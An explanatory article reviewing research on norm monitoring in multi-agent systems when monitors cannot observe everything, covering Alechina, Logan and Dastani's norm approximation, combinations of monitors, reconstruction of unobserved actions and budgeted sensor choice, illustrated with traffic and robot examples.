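# Natasha Alechina on norm monitoring with imperfect monitors

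## What does a norm monitor do, and when is it imperfect?

A norm monitor watches a multi-agent system and reports when an agent breaks a norm. In a multi-agent system, many agents, which may be programs, robots, firms or people, act on a shared environment, and each decides for itself what to do. A norm is a rule that defines which of the agents' behaviours are permissible. Monitoring is needed because the agents are able to break the norms.

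*Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (2014), by Natasha Alechina, Brian Logan and Mehdi Dastani, examines what a monitor can still establish when it cannot observe everything the norm mentions. Alechina and Logan were then computer scientists at the University of Nottingham, and Dastani was at Utrecht University. Alechina, a logician by training, has been professor of Safe and Responsible AI at the Open University of the Netherlands since September 2023, according to the page *Natasha Alechina* on the website of the ILLC, the Amsterdam logic institute where she did her doctorate.

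In *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Alechina, Logan and Dastani (2018) compare two ways the designers of a multi-agent system can deal with norm violations. The first, regimentation, makes violations impossible. The designers either build the norm into each agent's decision-making or let the environment ignore or undo a forbidden action, for instance by not delivering a message. The second leaves agents free to break the norm and sanctions them afterwards. Regimentation takes away much of the agents' autonomy. It also requires control over their actions or the effects of those actions, which nobody has over drivers on a public road. Sanctions avoid both problems but only work if the violation is observable, so the police can fine speeding only where they can measure speed.

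Alechina and colleagues point out that most earlier work on normative systems assumed this observability. In one of their counterexamples, a norm requires lecturers to return feedback to students by a deadline, and the system sends a reminder if they don't. Software can hardly judge whether a message contains proper feedback, but it can check for a grade and a minimum amount of text for each part of the assessment. On a long motorway, a camera can measure speed well enough at any one point, but equipment along the entire road would cost too much.

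### Conditional norms and how to detect a violation

The 2014 analysis covers conditional norms, which have a condition *c*, an obligation or prohibition concerning some statement *φ*, and a deadline *d*. They also carry a sanction, which the analysis of monitoring omits. Each of *c*, *φ* and *d* is a yes-or-no statement about a single state of the system, built from simpler facts with "and", "or" and "not". An obligation is written (*c*, O(*φ*), *d*) and a prohibition is written (*c*, P(*φ*), *d*).

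When the system reaches a state in which *c* holds, the norm becomes detached, meaning that it applies, and it continues to apply even if *c* stops being true. A detached obligation requires *φ* to come true no later than *d*, while a detached prohibition requires *φ* to stay false until *d* comes true. The deadline can be any recognisable event, not just a clock time.

The paper's running example is a ringway road with three positions. A car enters at position 1, passes position 2 at 60, 70 or 80 mph, and leaves the stretch at position 3. The limit is 60 mph. This norm can be written as a prohibition or as an obligation, and the same laps violate both versions. Under the prohibition, once a car has been at position 1, it must not be at position 2 doing 70 or 80 mph until it reaches position 3. Under the obligation, once a car has been at position 1, it must be at position 2 doing 60 mph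 before it reaches position 3.

To detect violations, the algorithm reads a path, the sequence of states that the system passes through, one state at a time. Its only memory is a flag that records whether the norm is currently detached. The flag starts down. For an obligation, each state triggers the following steps:

1. If *c* holds, raise the flag.
2. If the flag is up, and *d* holds while *φ* does not, report a violation and stop.
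3. If the flag is up and *φ* holds, lower the flag, because the agent has done what the norm required.

For a prohibition, *φ* and *d* swap roles. While the flag is set, a state where *φ* holds and *d* does not is a violation, and a state where *d* holds clears the flag. If the path ends without a violation, the algorithm reports none.

When a driver does a lap at 70, the flag goes up at position 1 under both the prohibition and the obligation. Under the prohibition, the algorithm reports a violation at position 2, where it finds the forbidden speed. Under the obligation, it doesn't report one until position 3, because the deadline has not arrived at position 2. The same drivers violate both versions of the norm, but the monitor can report the violation sooner under the prohibition, which would matter to anyone who wants to intervene early.

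Under the rules, if *φ* and *d* become true in the same state, neither an obligation nor a prohibition is violated. An obligation also counts as not violated if its deadline lies beyond the end of the path. A single flag can't record how many times a norm has been triggered. If a student hands in two essays before receiving any feedback, the flag is already up at the second submission, and one piece of feedback lowers it for both. A designer who wants feedback on each essay has to write a separate norm for each.

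The running time grows linearly with the length of the path, while the memory needed does not depend on that length. Alechina and colleagues compare this with monitoring arbitrary formulas of past-time linear temporal logic (PLTL), a language for statements about the present and earlier states. Monitoring those formulas also takes time linear in the length of the path, but the memory needed grows with the size of the formula. They doubt the difference would matter much in practice.

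PLTL provides a second, exact definition of a violation. The violation formula for an obligation holds in a state if the deadline is true there and the required statement is false. The condition must also be true in that state, or have been true in an earlier one with neither the required statement nor the deadline coming true in between. For a prohibition, the forbidden statement must be true and the deadline false, and the same clause about the past applies. A path violates the norm if the violation formula holds in some state along it.

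This simplicity limits what conditional norms can express. Repeating every state on a path never changes the algorithm's answer, because processing the same state again leaves the flag as it was. Conditional norms therefore cannot express a rule such as "never brake in two consecutive states", since duplicating states can make a compliant path violate it. Full PLTL can express this rule. The authors accept the restriction partly because conditional norms are easier to approximate when the monitor cannot observe everything.

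### A monitor as a set of queries

The algorithm has to evaluate *c*, *φ* and *d* in every state, which a monitor may be unable to do. Alechina and colleagues therefore describe a monitor by a finite set of queries, the yes-or-no tests that it can run on a state, such as "Is the object a car?" or "Is it moving faster than 100 mph?" The monitor gets no other information about the state.

Two states are indistinguishable if all of the monitor's queries have the same answers in both. Two paths are indistinguishable if their states are indistinguishable at every step. The queries thus sort all possible paths into groups, and the monitor can identify which group a path belongs to but can't distinguish between paths in the same group.

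Its verdict on a path depends on the whole group:

- *violated*, if every path in the group violates the norm;
- *obeyed*, if no path in the group violates it;
- *undefined*, if the group contains paths of both kinds.

The first of these does not require the violations to occur at the same place. An average-speed camera, for example, can establish that a driver broke the limit somewhere on a stretch of road, but not where.

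A cheap camera on the ringway can tell which position the car is at and can tell "60 or 70" from "80", but it cannot tell 60 from 70. It has four queries, one for each position and one for the speed band. Four yes-or-no answers could sort states into sixteen types, but only four types occur, because a car is in exactly one place and has at most one speed. These are position 1, position 3, position 2 in the lower band, and position 2 at 80. The results for single laps are as follows.

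| Speed at position 2 | Did the driver break the limit? | What the camera registers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mph | no | 60 or 70 | undefined |
| 70 mph | yes | 60 or 70 | undefined |
| 80 mph | yes | 80 | violated |

The camera catches the driver at 80 but not the driver at 70, which is a missed violation if the operator acts only on definite verdicts. The monitor raises no false alarms, but it can never clear a driver who completes a lap, because "Obeyed" appears nowhere in the last column. As the top row shows, even the most careful driver leaves the same record as one who was 10 mph over.

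In the paper's example, cars go round repeatedly, and the sets it prints for "violated" and "undefined" overlap, which they would not if each car made a single lap. A path with one lap at 80 and another at 60 fits both descriptions. Under the paper's definition, that path belongs only among the violations, because every path the monitor cannot distinguish from it also contains the lap at 80.

### Imperfect for which norm, on which paths?

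A monitor is perfect for a norm if it can classify every path as obeying or violating the norm, and so never returns "undefined". Otherwise it is imperfect. Whether a monitor is perfect depends on the norm and the set of possible paths, so it makes little sense to call a device imperfect in itself. If the limit on the ringway were raised to 70, the same camera would become perfect, because "80" would then coincide with "too fast". It would also be perfect if the limit stayed at 60 but no car ever did exactly 70, because the laps it could not classify would no longer occur.

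The second case should make an operator a little uneasy, because a monitor whose perfection depends on the agents' habits can become imperfect when those habits change, even if nobody changes the equipment.

The paper's Proposition 1 gives a safer guarantee based on the queries themselves. If *c*, *φ* and *d* can each be rewritten as a combination of the monitor's queries, then the monitor is perfect for the norm. In that case, each of the three statements has the same truth value in indistinguishable states, so if one path contains the pattern of a violation, every path indistinguishable from it contains the same pattern at the same positions. A group of indistinguishable paths therefore cannot include both violating and obeying paths. The ringway camera does not meet this condition because no combination of its answers is equivalent to "the speed is 60".

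When the operator adds a query, each group of paths either stays the same or splits into smaller groups. If a smaller group mixes violating and obeying paths, the group it came from did too, so extra queries never increase the number of undefined paths. They may not reduce it either. If the ringway camera could also recognise red cars, the laps at 60 and 70 would still be undefined.

Proposition 2 in the paper goes further and states an equivalence: one monitor's queries are included in another's *if and only if* the second monitor's undefined paths are included in the first's. The only proof given is the word "Straightforward". The "only if" half follows from the argument just given, but the "if" half is false. Suppose one monitor queries the car's position, whether its speed is 60, and whether it is red, and a second makes the same queries except the one about colour. Both are perfect for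 the speed limit, so neither has any undefined paths, and the second monitor's undefined paths are trivially included in the first's. The "if" half would then require the second monitor to have all of the first's queries, but it lacks the colour query. This counterexample comes from checking the printed statement directly, not from a published correction. The paper's later proofs do not use the false half, so the error has little effect on them. However, two monitors' verdicts are not enough to determine which has more queries, because a perfect monitor may have queries it does not need.

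### The same idea in runtime verification

Runtime verification means checking a program while it runs, and its researchers face the same problem whenever part of the run is hidden. In Bollig's lecture notes, *Runtime Verification* (2026), a monitor's verdict is "true" if the property holds on every execution compatible with the observations so far, "false" if it holds on none of them, and "?" otherwise. This is the 2014 scheme with different labels and the addition of time. The observer has seen only the beginning of an execution, so "?" may later become a definite verdict. In one of Bollig's examples, an invisible error always leads eventually to a visible signal, so the observer will find out about the error, but there is no upper limit on how long that takes. The case of the driver at 70 is different, because nothing the camera registers later on the lap will distinguish that lap from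 one at 60.

So "?" can mean either that the future is still open or that the monitor cannot observe something that has already happened. Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, distinguish these cases by adding an "undefined" verdict and two intermediate ones to the usual three. Their case study is a simulated rover that inspects barrels of nuclear waste, with a monitor that sometimes cannot tell a cut in a barrel from a rust stain. An ordinary monitor treats a missing fact as false, so when the rover passes a cut barrel and the cut is missing from the data, the monitor wrongly infers that the rover has moved on from an undamaged barrel. The modified monitor gives neither a "true" nor a "false" verdict in this case. Ferrando and Malvone prove that whenever it does give one of those verdicts, a monitor with full information would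 give the same one. They also let the monitor remove some of the gaps in what it can observe, within a resource limit, choosing those that matter most to the property being checked. Alechina and Logan have also moved into this field with work on surgical robots. Gogoladze, Alechina and colleagues (2025), in *Run-time verification of robot-assisted surgery using visual input*, study monitoring from images.

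A monitor can also estimate what it did not observe. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (2026) traces this approach back to work by Stoller and colleagues, one of the oldest papers on partial observability in the field. Their monitor checks only samples of the run, to save computing effort, and fills in the gaps with a statistical model of the program. It then computes the probability that the run satisfies the property. On the ringway, given a model of how people drive there, such a monitor would report something like "probably speeding" instead of "undefined". An operator who fines drivers on that basis has to accept some false alarms, which the three-verdict monitor avoids as long as its queries give correct answers.

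*Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) divides earlier remedies for imperfect norm monitoring into those that add monitors and those that adapt the norms to what the monitors can observe. It proposes reconstructing the unobserved actions from the observed ones.

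## Can a weak monitor be made to detect more?

An operator whose monitor returns "undefined" too often can add a second one, and the two together may settle cases that neither settles alone. Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout worked out when such a combination catches every violation in *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems* (2013). The paper came out a year before the query-based analysis, and Dastani is the only person who worked on both.

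Bulling and colleagues treat a norm as the set of allowed paths. A monitor assigns to each path a set of candidates, the paths that its observations don't rule out. This set contains only the actual path if the monitor observes everything, and every possible path if it observes nothing. The query-based monitor's groups of indistinguishable paths are also candidate sets, and the same three verdicts apply. Bulling and colleagues combine two monitors by intersecting their candidate sets, which leaves only the paths that neither monitor can rule out.

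A monitor is *sound* for a norm if every violation it reports really happened, and *complete* if it reports every violation that happens. It is *sufficient* if it is both.

Most of the paper concerns monitors built from formulas of linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for statements about a whole path, such as "the car eventually leaves" or "the two cars are never in the same place". An LTL monitor registers only whether its formula is true of the path. Its candidates are all the paths that give the same answer, and the actual path is always one of them, so if every candidate violates the norm, the actual path does too. LTL monitors and their combinations are therefore always sound, and the only question is whether they are complete. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since even a monitor that registers nothing is sound. But it is not guaranteed for a noisy camera, which may register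 something that never happened and so rule out the actual path.

A single LTL monitor sorts paths into two classes. Unless every path obeys the norm or every path violates it, one monitor is sufficient only if its formula is equivalent to the norm or its negation, so a complicated norm needs an equally complicated monitor. Combining monitors avoids this, because *n* simple monitors can sort paths into as many as 2ⁿ classes. In an example from the paper, the norm requires exactly one of two facts to hold in the second state of the path. Neither a monitor for the first fact nor a monitor for the second is sufficient alone, but the two together are. A single monitor for "both facts hold" is not sufficient either, because it gives the same result when one fact holds as when neither does.

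### Three monitors at a bottleneck

The paper's main example has two cars approaching a narrow stretch of road from opposite ends. At each step a car either waits or moves forward, first onto the bottleneck and then past it. The norm forbids the left car from entering next while both cars are still in front of the bottleneck, because the right car has priority. It also forbids the two cars from ever being on the bottleneck together.

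Three monitors each check one statement about what the right car does whenever the left car enters. Monitor A checks that the right car stays in front of the bottleneck, monitor B that it stays on the bottleneck, and monitor C that it enters at the same moment. If the left car never enters, all three statements count as true, because there is no entry at which they could fail.

| What the right car does as the left car enters | A | B | C | Norm |
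|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in front of the bottleneck | true | false | false | violated |
| Stays on the bottleneck | false | true | false | violated |
| Enters at the same moment | false | false | true | violated |
| Is just leaving, or has already left | false | false | false | obeyed |
| (The left car never enters) | true | true | true | obeyed |

Three true-or-false answers could give eight classes, but only five contain any paths, because the left car enters at most once and the right car does only one thing at that moment. Together, the first three classes contain all the violations and no other paths, so the combination is sufficient.

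The paper says that each monitor detects one kind of violation, but under its own definitions, each monitor alone detects nothing if a car may wait forever. When A's statement is true, the left car may have pushed in ahead of the right car, or it may never have moved. When the statement is false, the possible paths again include both violating and obeying ones. Any two monitors together catch two of the three kinds of violation, and all three are needed to catch every kind. An operator should therefore not discard a monitor merely because it detects nothing on its own.

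Another simple monitor in the paper does detect violations by itself. It checks whether the left car ever gets past the bottleneck before the right car has. Whenever that happens, the left car has broken the norm. The monitor misses the case in which the cars enter together and leave together.

### How hard is it to find a sufficient combination?

The paper's central theorem is that a combination of LTL monitors is sufficient exactly when no violating path produces the same answers from the monitors as an obeying path. An algorithm can test this by taking each possible combination of answers in turn and looking for one violating and one obeying path that both produce it.

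Bulling and colleagues prove that this test is PSPACE-complete. A problem is in PSPACE if a computer can solve it using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. The PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in that class, and all known algorithms for them take exponential time in the worst case. Here the input consists of the system, the monitors' formulas and the norm. There may be exponentially many combinations of answers, but the algorithm can check them one at a time, reusing the same memory. LTL model checking, which checks whether every path of a system satisfies a formula, is also PSPACE-complete, so in this sense testing a set of monitors is no harder than ordinary verification.

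Deciding whether a collection of monitors contains a sufficient subset is also PSPACE-complete. Adding an LTL monitor, like adding a query, never loses a detection, so some subset is sufficient exactly when the whole collection is. The operator can therefore just test the whole collection. Finding the cheapest sufficient subset would be more useful to the operator, but the paper leaves costs to future work.

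It also leaves faulty monitors to future work. When monitors can be faulty, adding one can do harm. If one monitor rules out the actual path, the combination may raise a false alarm. If two monitors contradict each other, no candidate paths remain, and the definitions then count the norm as both violated and obeyed, since any claim about all members of an empty set is true.

### Networks of monitors

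Somebody has to collect the monitors' results to intersect their candidate sets. In road traffic or a power grid, a central collector can become overloaded, and monitoring stops if it breaks down. In *Norm Monitoring Through Observation Sharing*, Testerink, Dastani and Meyer proposed a decentralised method in which a network of monitors shares observations. In *Security and Robustness Issues in Collaborative Runtime Verification*, Testerink, Bulling and Dastani described a later variant in which each monitor combines its observations with the answers it receives and passes on only the resulting verdict.

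Their example is a roadside board that warns drivers of traffic jams. The operator wants to know whether a car that passed the board got stuck anyway. Each of the two routes beyond the board has a short-range monitor that can recognise the car and a jam. A third monitor, with a long-range radio, collects their verdicts and sends the result to a fourth at the board.

In the later paper, a network is *k*-robust if it can still answer its target questions after any *k* monitors fail, not counting the monitors that have to deliver the answers. The traffic network is only 0-robust, because all four monitors are essential. If the two route monitors could switch to long-range radio, which uses more energy, the network would still work if the collector failed.

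Networks also create a privacy risk, because an attacker can pretend to be one of the monitors and ask the others for their verdicts. The paper's conclusion that the car's route stays private in the traffic example, even if the attacker obtains all four verdicts, is too strong. The definition of safety requires only that no combination of verdicts be equivalent to the secret, so the attacker may still be able to work out the route in some cases. If a route monitor reports that the car was stuck in a jam on the route it watches, anyone who obtains that verdict learns which way the car went, so the route stays private only if the car avoids the jams.

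### Getting more out of the same sensors

In *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, Natalia Criado and Jose Such leave both the norm and the sensors as they are, and infer the actions that no sensor observed. They do this because extra monitors may cost too much, and because norm approximation, which replaces the norm with a weaker one that the monitor can check, doesn't help if the norm is a law or contract that the operator cannot change.

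In their example, three robots serve six offices, and no robot may move into an office that another robot occupies. Cameras cover only some of the corridors. The robots start in offices *a*, *d* and *e*. In the first step, a camera records robot 1 moving from *a* to *b*, while robots 2 and 3 both move into *a* unseen. In the second step, a camera records robot 3 moving from *a* to *b*. Robot 3 must therefore have moved from *e* to *a* in the first step, when robot 1 still occupied *a*, so it broke the norm. Robot 2 started in *d*, from which it could only reach *a* or *e*. Both were occupied, so it also broke the norm, although the monitor can't determine which move it made. A monitor that used only the recorded moves would have missed both violations.

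Criado and Such call the first violation "identified" and the second "discovered". The monitor reports a discovered violation because every remaining possibility is a violation, which is the same reasoning as in the 2013 paper.

They offer two algorithms, full and approximate reconstruction. Full reconstruction goes through every joint combination of unseen actions that fits what the monitor has established about the situation before and after, and concludes that an action occurred only if it appears in all of them. Its running time grows exponentially. Approximate reconstruction lists each agent's possible actions separately, which takes only polynomial time, and also checks whether every action on an agent's list is forbidden. Both are designed to avoid false alarms, but they need a complete and correct list of possible actions and their effects. The model also assumes that only the agents'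 actions change the world.

An operator can also choose which agents to watch. Criado and Such (2016), in *Selective Norm Monitoring*, consider a monitor that can observe only a fixed number of agents at each step. The monitor predicts each agent's possible next actions and scores the agent by multiplying the share of those actions that might violate a prohibition or fulfil an obligation by the share that certainly would. It observes the agents with the highest scores, and does not need to observe agents that have only one possible action.

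In the file-sharing example, users must not open a file that somebody else has open. One user has a file open and can only upload, download or close it. The norm doesn't cover any of these actions, so this user's score is zero. Another user could end the session, open a free file or open the one already in use. One of these three actions would break the norm, so this user's score is 1/3 × 1/3, and the monitor watches this user.

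Both papers test their methods in simulations. The reconstruction experiments compare approximate reconstruction with a monitor that uses only observed actions, and the selection experiments compare the approximate version of the ranking with a random choice of agents. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of violations that the simpler monitor detects, then the percentage detected with the new method. The reconstruction figures include both identified and discovered violations.

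| Experiment | 20% observed | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction, robots in offices | 11 → 23 | 31 → 52 | 55 → 81 | 78 → 95 |
| Reconstruction, random actions and norms | 18 → 56 | 35 → 68 | 49 → 72 | 65 → 80 |
| Selection, random actions and norms | 13 → 26 | 26 → 43 | 40 → 61 | 52 → 76 |
| Selection, patient confidentiality | 20 → 33 | 40 → 57 | 60 → 77 | 80 → 95 |

In the robot experiment, Criado and Such simulated up to 500 offices and 250 robots, with random corridors and cameras. They repeated each 100-step simulation 100 times. In the second experiment, they generated the agents' abilities, the actions and the norms at random and ran 1,000 repetitions. Reconstruction detected 44% of violations in the second experiment even when the chance of observing an action was zero, because the monitor could always tell which agents had done nothing, and most agents had few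 actions to choose from.

Reconstruction helps less as the number of possible actions grows. With two possible actions in the system, it raised detection from 53% to 98%, but with 128, only from 31% to 39%. Full reconstruction was feasible only in small scenarios. In the small robot scenarios, it did no better than the approximate version, which benefited from discovered violations. With random actions and norms, full reconstruction detected 56% of violations when the monitor observed 40% of actions, compared with 45% for the approximate version.

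The patient confidentiality experiment used more than 2,900 real regulations from US states on releasing data about patients with communicable diseases. Simulated doctors each decided at random whether to check the law before sending a patient's data.

In all four experiments, the agents acted at random and did not react to being watched. This probably makes the selection method look better than it is. An agent that knew the ranking rule could predict when the monitor would be looking elsewhere and break the norm then, but it could not predict this if the monitor chose at random.

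### Choosing sensors within a budget

Many operators have to buy and install their sensors first, so they cannot redirect them at every step. Criado (2018), in *Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-agent Systems*, addresses the question of cost that the 2013 paper left open. Each device has a price and reveals certain actions and facts, and the operator has a fixed budget. The value of a set of devices is the sum of its coverage of each norm. Coverage is the fraction of the norm's elements (the regulated action and the conditions that start and end the norm) that the devices can observe or infer.

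In Criado's smart home, residents must not turn the thermostat up, must not turn it down, and must not open the window while the air conditioning is on. A climate sensor costs 5, a window sensor costs 1, and the budget is 5. The window sensor alone detects no violations, because it registers that somebody has opened the window but not whether the air conditioning is on. The climate sensor covers both thermostat norms completely and two of the three elements of the window norm, which gives it a value of 8/3, compared with 1/3 for the window sensor. Both sensors together would cover all three norms completely, but they cost 6, which is over the budget.

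Finding the best affordable set is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Criado therefore uses a greedy method that adds one device at a time. It runs twice, once choosing the device that adds the most value and once choosing the device that adds the most value per unit of cost, and keeps the better result. The value has diminishing returns, meaning that a device never adds more to a set than it would to a smaller set contained in it. This guarantees at least ½(1 − 1/e), or about 32%, of the best possible value. The guarantee applies only to coverage, so a set with high coverage may still detect few violations if nobody breaks the norms it covers.

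Criado proves that the monitor raises no false alarms if its devices are accurate and it starts with full information about the initial state. An appendix considers devices that can fail. Criado uses simulations to measure how much the monitor detects, counting violations and fulfilments together. Over 1,000 random simulations with varying budgets, the greedy choice detected 7% to 16% more than buying the cheapest devices until the money ran out. In scenarios small enough to try every affordable set, it achieved 89% of the best possible result.

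In the random simulations, the 2016 method, which chooses afresh at every step, gave slightly better results than a fixed set of devices, but the difference was not statistically significant and the fixed set needed 71% to 94% less computing time. Criado then ran both on four standard planning problems, including logistics and intrusion detection, in which the norms were still random but the agent pursued a goal instead of acting at random. The fixed set detected between 17% and 114% more in these problems. One reason is that almost any action was possible in three of the four, which made prediction difficult. The other reason, which would remain even if predictions improved, is that a monitor can report a broken obligation only if it establishes that the required action did not occur at any time before the deadline. It cannot do this if it was observing something else for part of that time.

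## If the monitor cannot be improved, which norm can be enforced instead?

An operator who can neither buy better sensors nor make better use of the existing ones can still replace the norm. In 2014, Alechina and colleagues showed how to compute a replacement, which they call an approximation. An approximation is a conditional norm stated only in terms of the monitor's queries, so the monitor is perfect for it, and every path that violates it also violates the original norm. They look for the approximation that misses the fewest violations of the original.

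Operators already do something like this informally. On a long motorway, a few accurate cameras turn the speed limit into a ban on speeding near a camera, while many cheap, imprecise ones turn it into a slightly higher limit that applies in more places. The 2014 construction gives the best norm for whichever set of cameras the operator has, but it doesn't determine which set to use.

### Approximating a single statement

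A monitor that cannot evaluate one of a norm's three statements, *c*, *φ* and *d*, in every state may still be able to evaluate it in some. To find out which, the designer needs a background theory *T*, a list of facts that hold in every state and link the queries to the norm. On the ringway, *T* contains facts such as "a car is always in exactly one position" and "80 mph is not 60 or 70 mph". *T* can be empty, in which case only logic connects the queries to the norm. For example, a monitor that can only query "*p* or *q*" still gets the answer "yes" whenever *p* is true.

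An observation type, written θ, is one complete set of answers to the queries. For each type, the designer considers all the states that *T* allows and that would produce those answers, and checks whether *φ* is true in them. This gives two approximations:

- The *best inner approximation*, *φ*−, is true in exactly those types where *φ* is true in every such state. It is the weakest query statement that implies *φ*.
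- The *best outer approximation*, *φ*+, is true in exactly those types where *φ* is true in at least one such state. It is the strongest query statement that *φ* implies.

Let val(*ψ*) be the set of complete state descriptions, consistent with *T*, in which *ψ* is true. Then *φ*− is the disjunction of all types θ for which val(θ) ⊆ val(*φ*), and *φ*+ is the disjunction of all types θ for which val(θ) ∩ val(*φ*) is not empty. If the queries can express *φ* exactly, both approximations are equivalent to *φ*.

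On the ringway, the camera cannot tell 60 from 70. The inner approximation of "at position 2 doing 70 or 80" is therefore "at position 2 and not doing 60 or 70", which leaves 80 as the only forbidden speed. The outer approximation is "at position 2", because both speed bands the camera can distinguish contain a forbidden speed.

### Assembling the new norm

The new norm uses the following approximations.

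| Original norm | Condition | Required or forbidden statement | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation (*c*, O(*φ*), *d*) | *c*− | *φ*+ | *d*− |
| Prohibition (*c*, P(*φ*), *d*) | *c*− | *φ*− | *d*+ |

Each choice gives the agent the benefit of the doubt. Obligations and prohibitions start to apply only when their condition has certainly occurred. An obligation counts as fulfilled as soon as the agent may have done what it requires, and its deadline takes effect only when it has certainly arrived. A prohibition covers only states that are certainly forbidden, and it ends as soon as its deadline may have arrived.

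This is also why there are no false alarms. If a path violates the approximate prohibition, then *c*− holds in some state, *φ*− holds in that state or a later one, and *d*+ is false from the first state to the second. Since *c*− implies *c*, *φ*− implies *φ*, and *d* implies *d*+, the original condition *c* holds in the first state, the forbidden statement *φ* holds in the second, and the original deadline *d* is false throughout. The path therefore violates the original prohibition too.

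If a path violates the approximate obligation, *φ*+ stayed false from the moment *c*− held until *d*− arrived, so *φ* stayed false too. The original deadline may have passed earlier, in a state where the monitor couldn't confirm it, so the monitor may report a violation late. But it never reports one that didn't happen, as long as *T* is true and the queries give correct answers.

### The ringway example, completed

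The camera can query positions 1 and 3 directly, so the speed limit's condition and deadline stay the same and only the forbidden statement changes. Under the new prohibition, a car that has been at position 1 must not be at position 2 at any speed other than 60 or 70 until it reaches position 3, which in effect raises the limit to 70.

| Speed at position 2 | Did the driver break the original limit? | Prohibition with *φ*− | Prohibition with *φ*+ instead |
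|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mph | no | no report | false alarm |
| 70 mph | yes | missed violation | reported |
| 80 mph | yes | reported | reported |

With the approximate norm, the monitor detects one of the two violations and raises no false alarm. The outer approximation would forbid cars from being at position 2 at all, so the monitor would report all three laps, including the lawful one.

The obligation version of the limit becomes "be at position 2 doing 60 or 70 before reaching position 3", and again only the lap at 80 violates it. The paper mistakenly prints the outer approximation of "at position 2 doing 60" as θ₂, the type for 80, which would require drivers to do 80. By the paper's own definition, it should be θ₁, the type for "60 or 70".

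The result for the prohibition also depends on *T* including the fact that a car at position 2 is doing 60, 70 or 80. The paper mentions only that a car has at most one speed. Suppose cars can also do 40. If the camera detects that "60 or 70" is false, the car may be doing 40, which the prohibition doesn't cover. No type is then certainly forbidden, so *φ*− is never true and the approximate prohibition detects nothing. The approximate obligation still detects the lap at 80, because a car doing 40 would also break an obligation to do 60. The two versions of the limit used to be interchangeable but now give different results, so a designer should check which possibilities *T* allows before choosing between them.

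### Optimal on every system that fits the theory

An approximation is optimal if, in every system where *T* holds, its violations include all the violations of any other approximation. Any other norm stated in the same queries that detects a violation the optimal one misses must therefore also raise a false alarm in some system that *T* allows.

The proof that the construction meets this requirement works by swapping states. Suppose the monitor can detect a violation under some other norm that it misses under the constructed one. Detecting that violation must then depend on a state whose observation type leaves something uncertain, such as whether *c* is true. Replacing that state with another of the same type in which *c* is false doesn't change the monitor's answers, so the new path still violates the other norm, but it no longer violates the original. The other norm therefore produces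 a false alarm and is not an approximation. The paper gives part of the argument for prohibitions and leaves the remaining cases to the reader.

Alechina and colleagues require optimality over all systems because a norm fitted to one system could depend on a coincidence. If some observable event *p* happened to precede *c* on every path, the designer could use *p* in place of *c*. That norm would fail as soon as agents found a way to reach *c* without passing through *p*.

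This robustness means that the approximate norm can miss violations that the three-verdict monitor detects. Suppose that no car on the ringway can drive at 60, but *T* doesn't rule it out. Every lap that the camera registers as "60 or 70" is then a lap at 70. The three-verdict monitor returns "violated" for such a lap because it considers only the paths that are actually possible, but the approximate norm misses it. If the designer adds "no car does 60" to *T*, the new approximation will detect the laps at both 70 and 80. But if somebody later does drive at 60, they will be fined despite obeying the limit. *T* should therefore contain only facts that the designer is prepared to guarantee.

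If every sequence of states that *T* allows can really occur, the paths that violate the approximate norm are exactly those for which the three-verdict monitor returns "violated". The paper doesn't state this equivalence, but it follows from the definitions.

*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) addresses a related problem by approximating the monitor instead of the norm. Its monitors assign each sequence of observations a number between 0 and 1. Among deployable monitors that meet a caution requirement, it looks for the one with the smallest average difference from an ideal monitor over all sequences. That average can be small even when the error on a rare sequence is large, whereas the 2014 comparison holds for each path.

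### How expensive is the computation?

With *k* queries there are up to 2ᵏ observation types, so 30 queries can give more than a billion. The number of full state descriptions can also grow exponentially with the combined number of queries and basic facts in the norm. The designer does this work once, before monitoring starts. The monitor then runs the same one-flag algorithm as before.

Alechina and colleagues show that a much faster method is unlikely by reducing Craig interpolation, a known problem in logic, to norm approximation. In Craig interpolation, we are given a formula "*φ* implies *ψ*" that is always true and must find an interpolant, a statement *χ* that follows from *φ*, implies *ψ*, and uses only vocabulary common to both. For example, "the car is red and speeding" implies "the car is speeding or parked", and the interpolant is "the car is speeding".

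The reduction leaves *T* empty and takes the shared vocabulary as the monitor's queries. It turns *φ* into an obligation and *ψ* into a prohibition, both with a condition that is always true and a deadline that never comes. The best outer approximation *φ*+ is then an interpolant. It is the strongest statement in the shared vocabulary that follows from *φ*. Craig's theorem guarantees that some interpolant exists, so *φ*+ implies that interpolant and hence *ψ*. Any method for approximating norms can therefore find interpolants.

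The argument for the obligation also works for the prohibition, since *ψ*− is an interpolant too. Agents can violate a prohibition that never ends, so the objection that the approximation is trivial applies at most to the obligation, which nobody can violate if its deadline never comes.

Some interpolants are exponentially longer than the input, and so take exponential time to write down, if some problem in NP ∩ coNP is too hard for circuits of subexponential size. NP ∩ coNP is the class of problems where both "yes" and "no" answers have short proofs. Cryptographers commonly assume that such a hard problem exists, but nobody has proved it. The bound is also for the worst case, and a norm that mentions only a few facts may be easy to approximate.

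The paper contains no experiments, so it does not show how many violations an optimal approximation would miss in a realistic system. The traffic jam example shows that such an approximation can miss all of them.

### Is a missed violation better than an unfair punishment?

Alechina and colleagues prefer missed violations to false alarms because they don't want the system to punish agents who obeyed the norm. This is a good reason when a report leads directly to a fine, but a much weaker one when a false alarm does little harm and a missed violation can injure somebody. If a robot must stay out of a room while people are in it, stopping it needlessly for a minute is better than letting it in.

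A designer in that position can reverse every sign. The prohibition becomes (*c*+, P(*φ*+), *d*−) and the obligation becomes (*c*+, O(*φ*−), *d*+). Every violation of the original norm then also violates the new one, but the new norm produces some false alarms. The 2014 paper doesn't develop this version, but the same argument works in reverse. An operator could also use both norms, fining agents who violate the weaker norm and looking more closely at those who violate only the stronger one. On the ringway, that would mean looking more closely at everyone doing 60 or 70, which wouldn't help much without a better camera.

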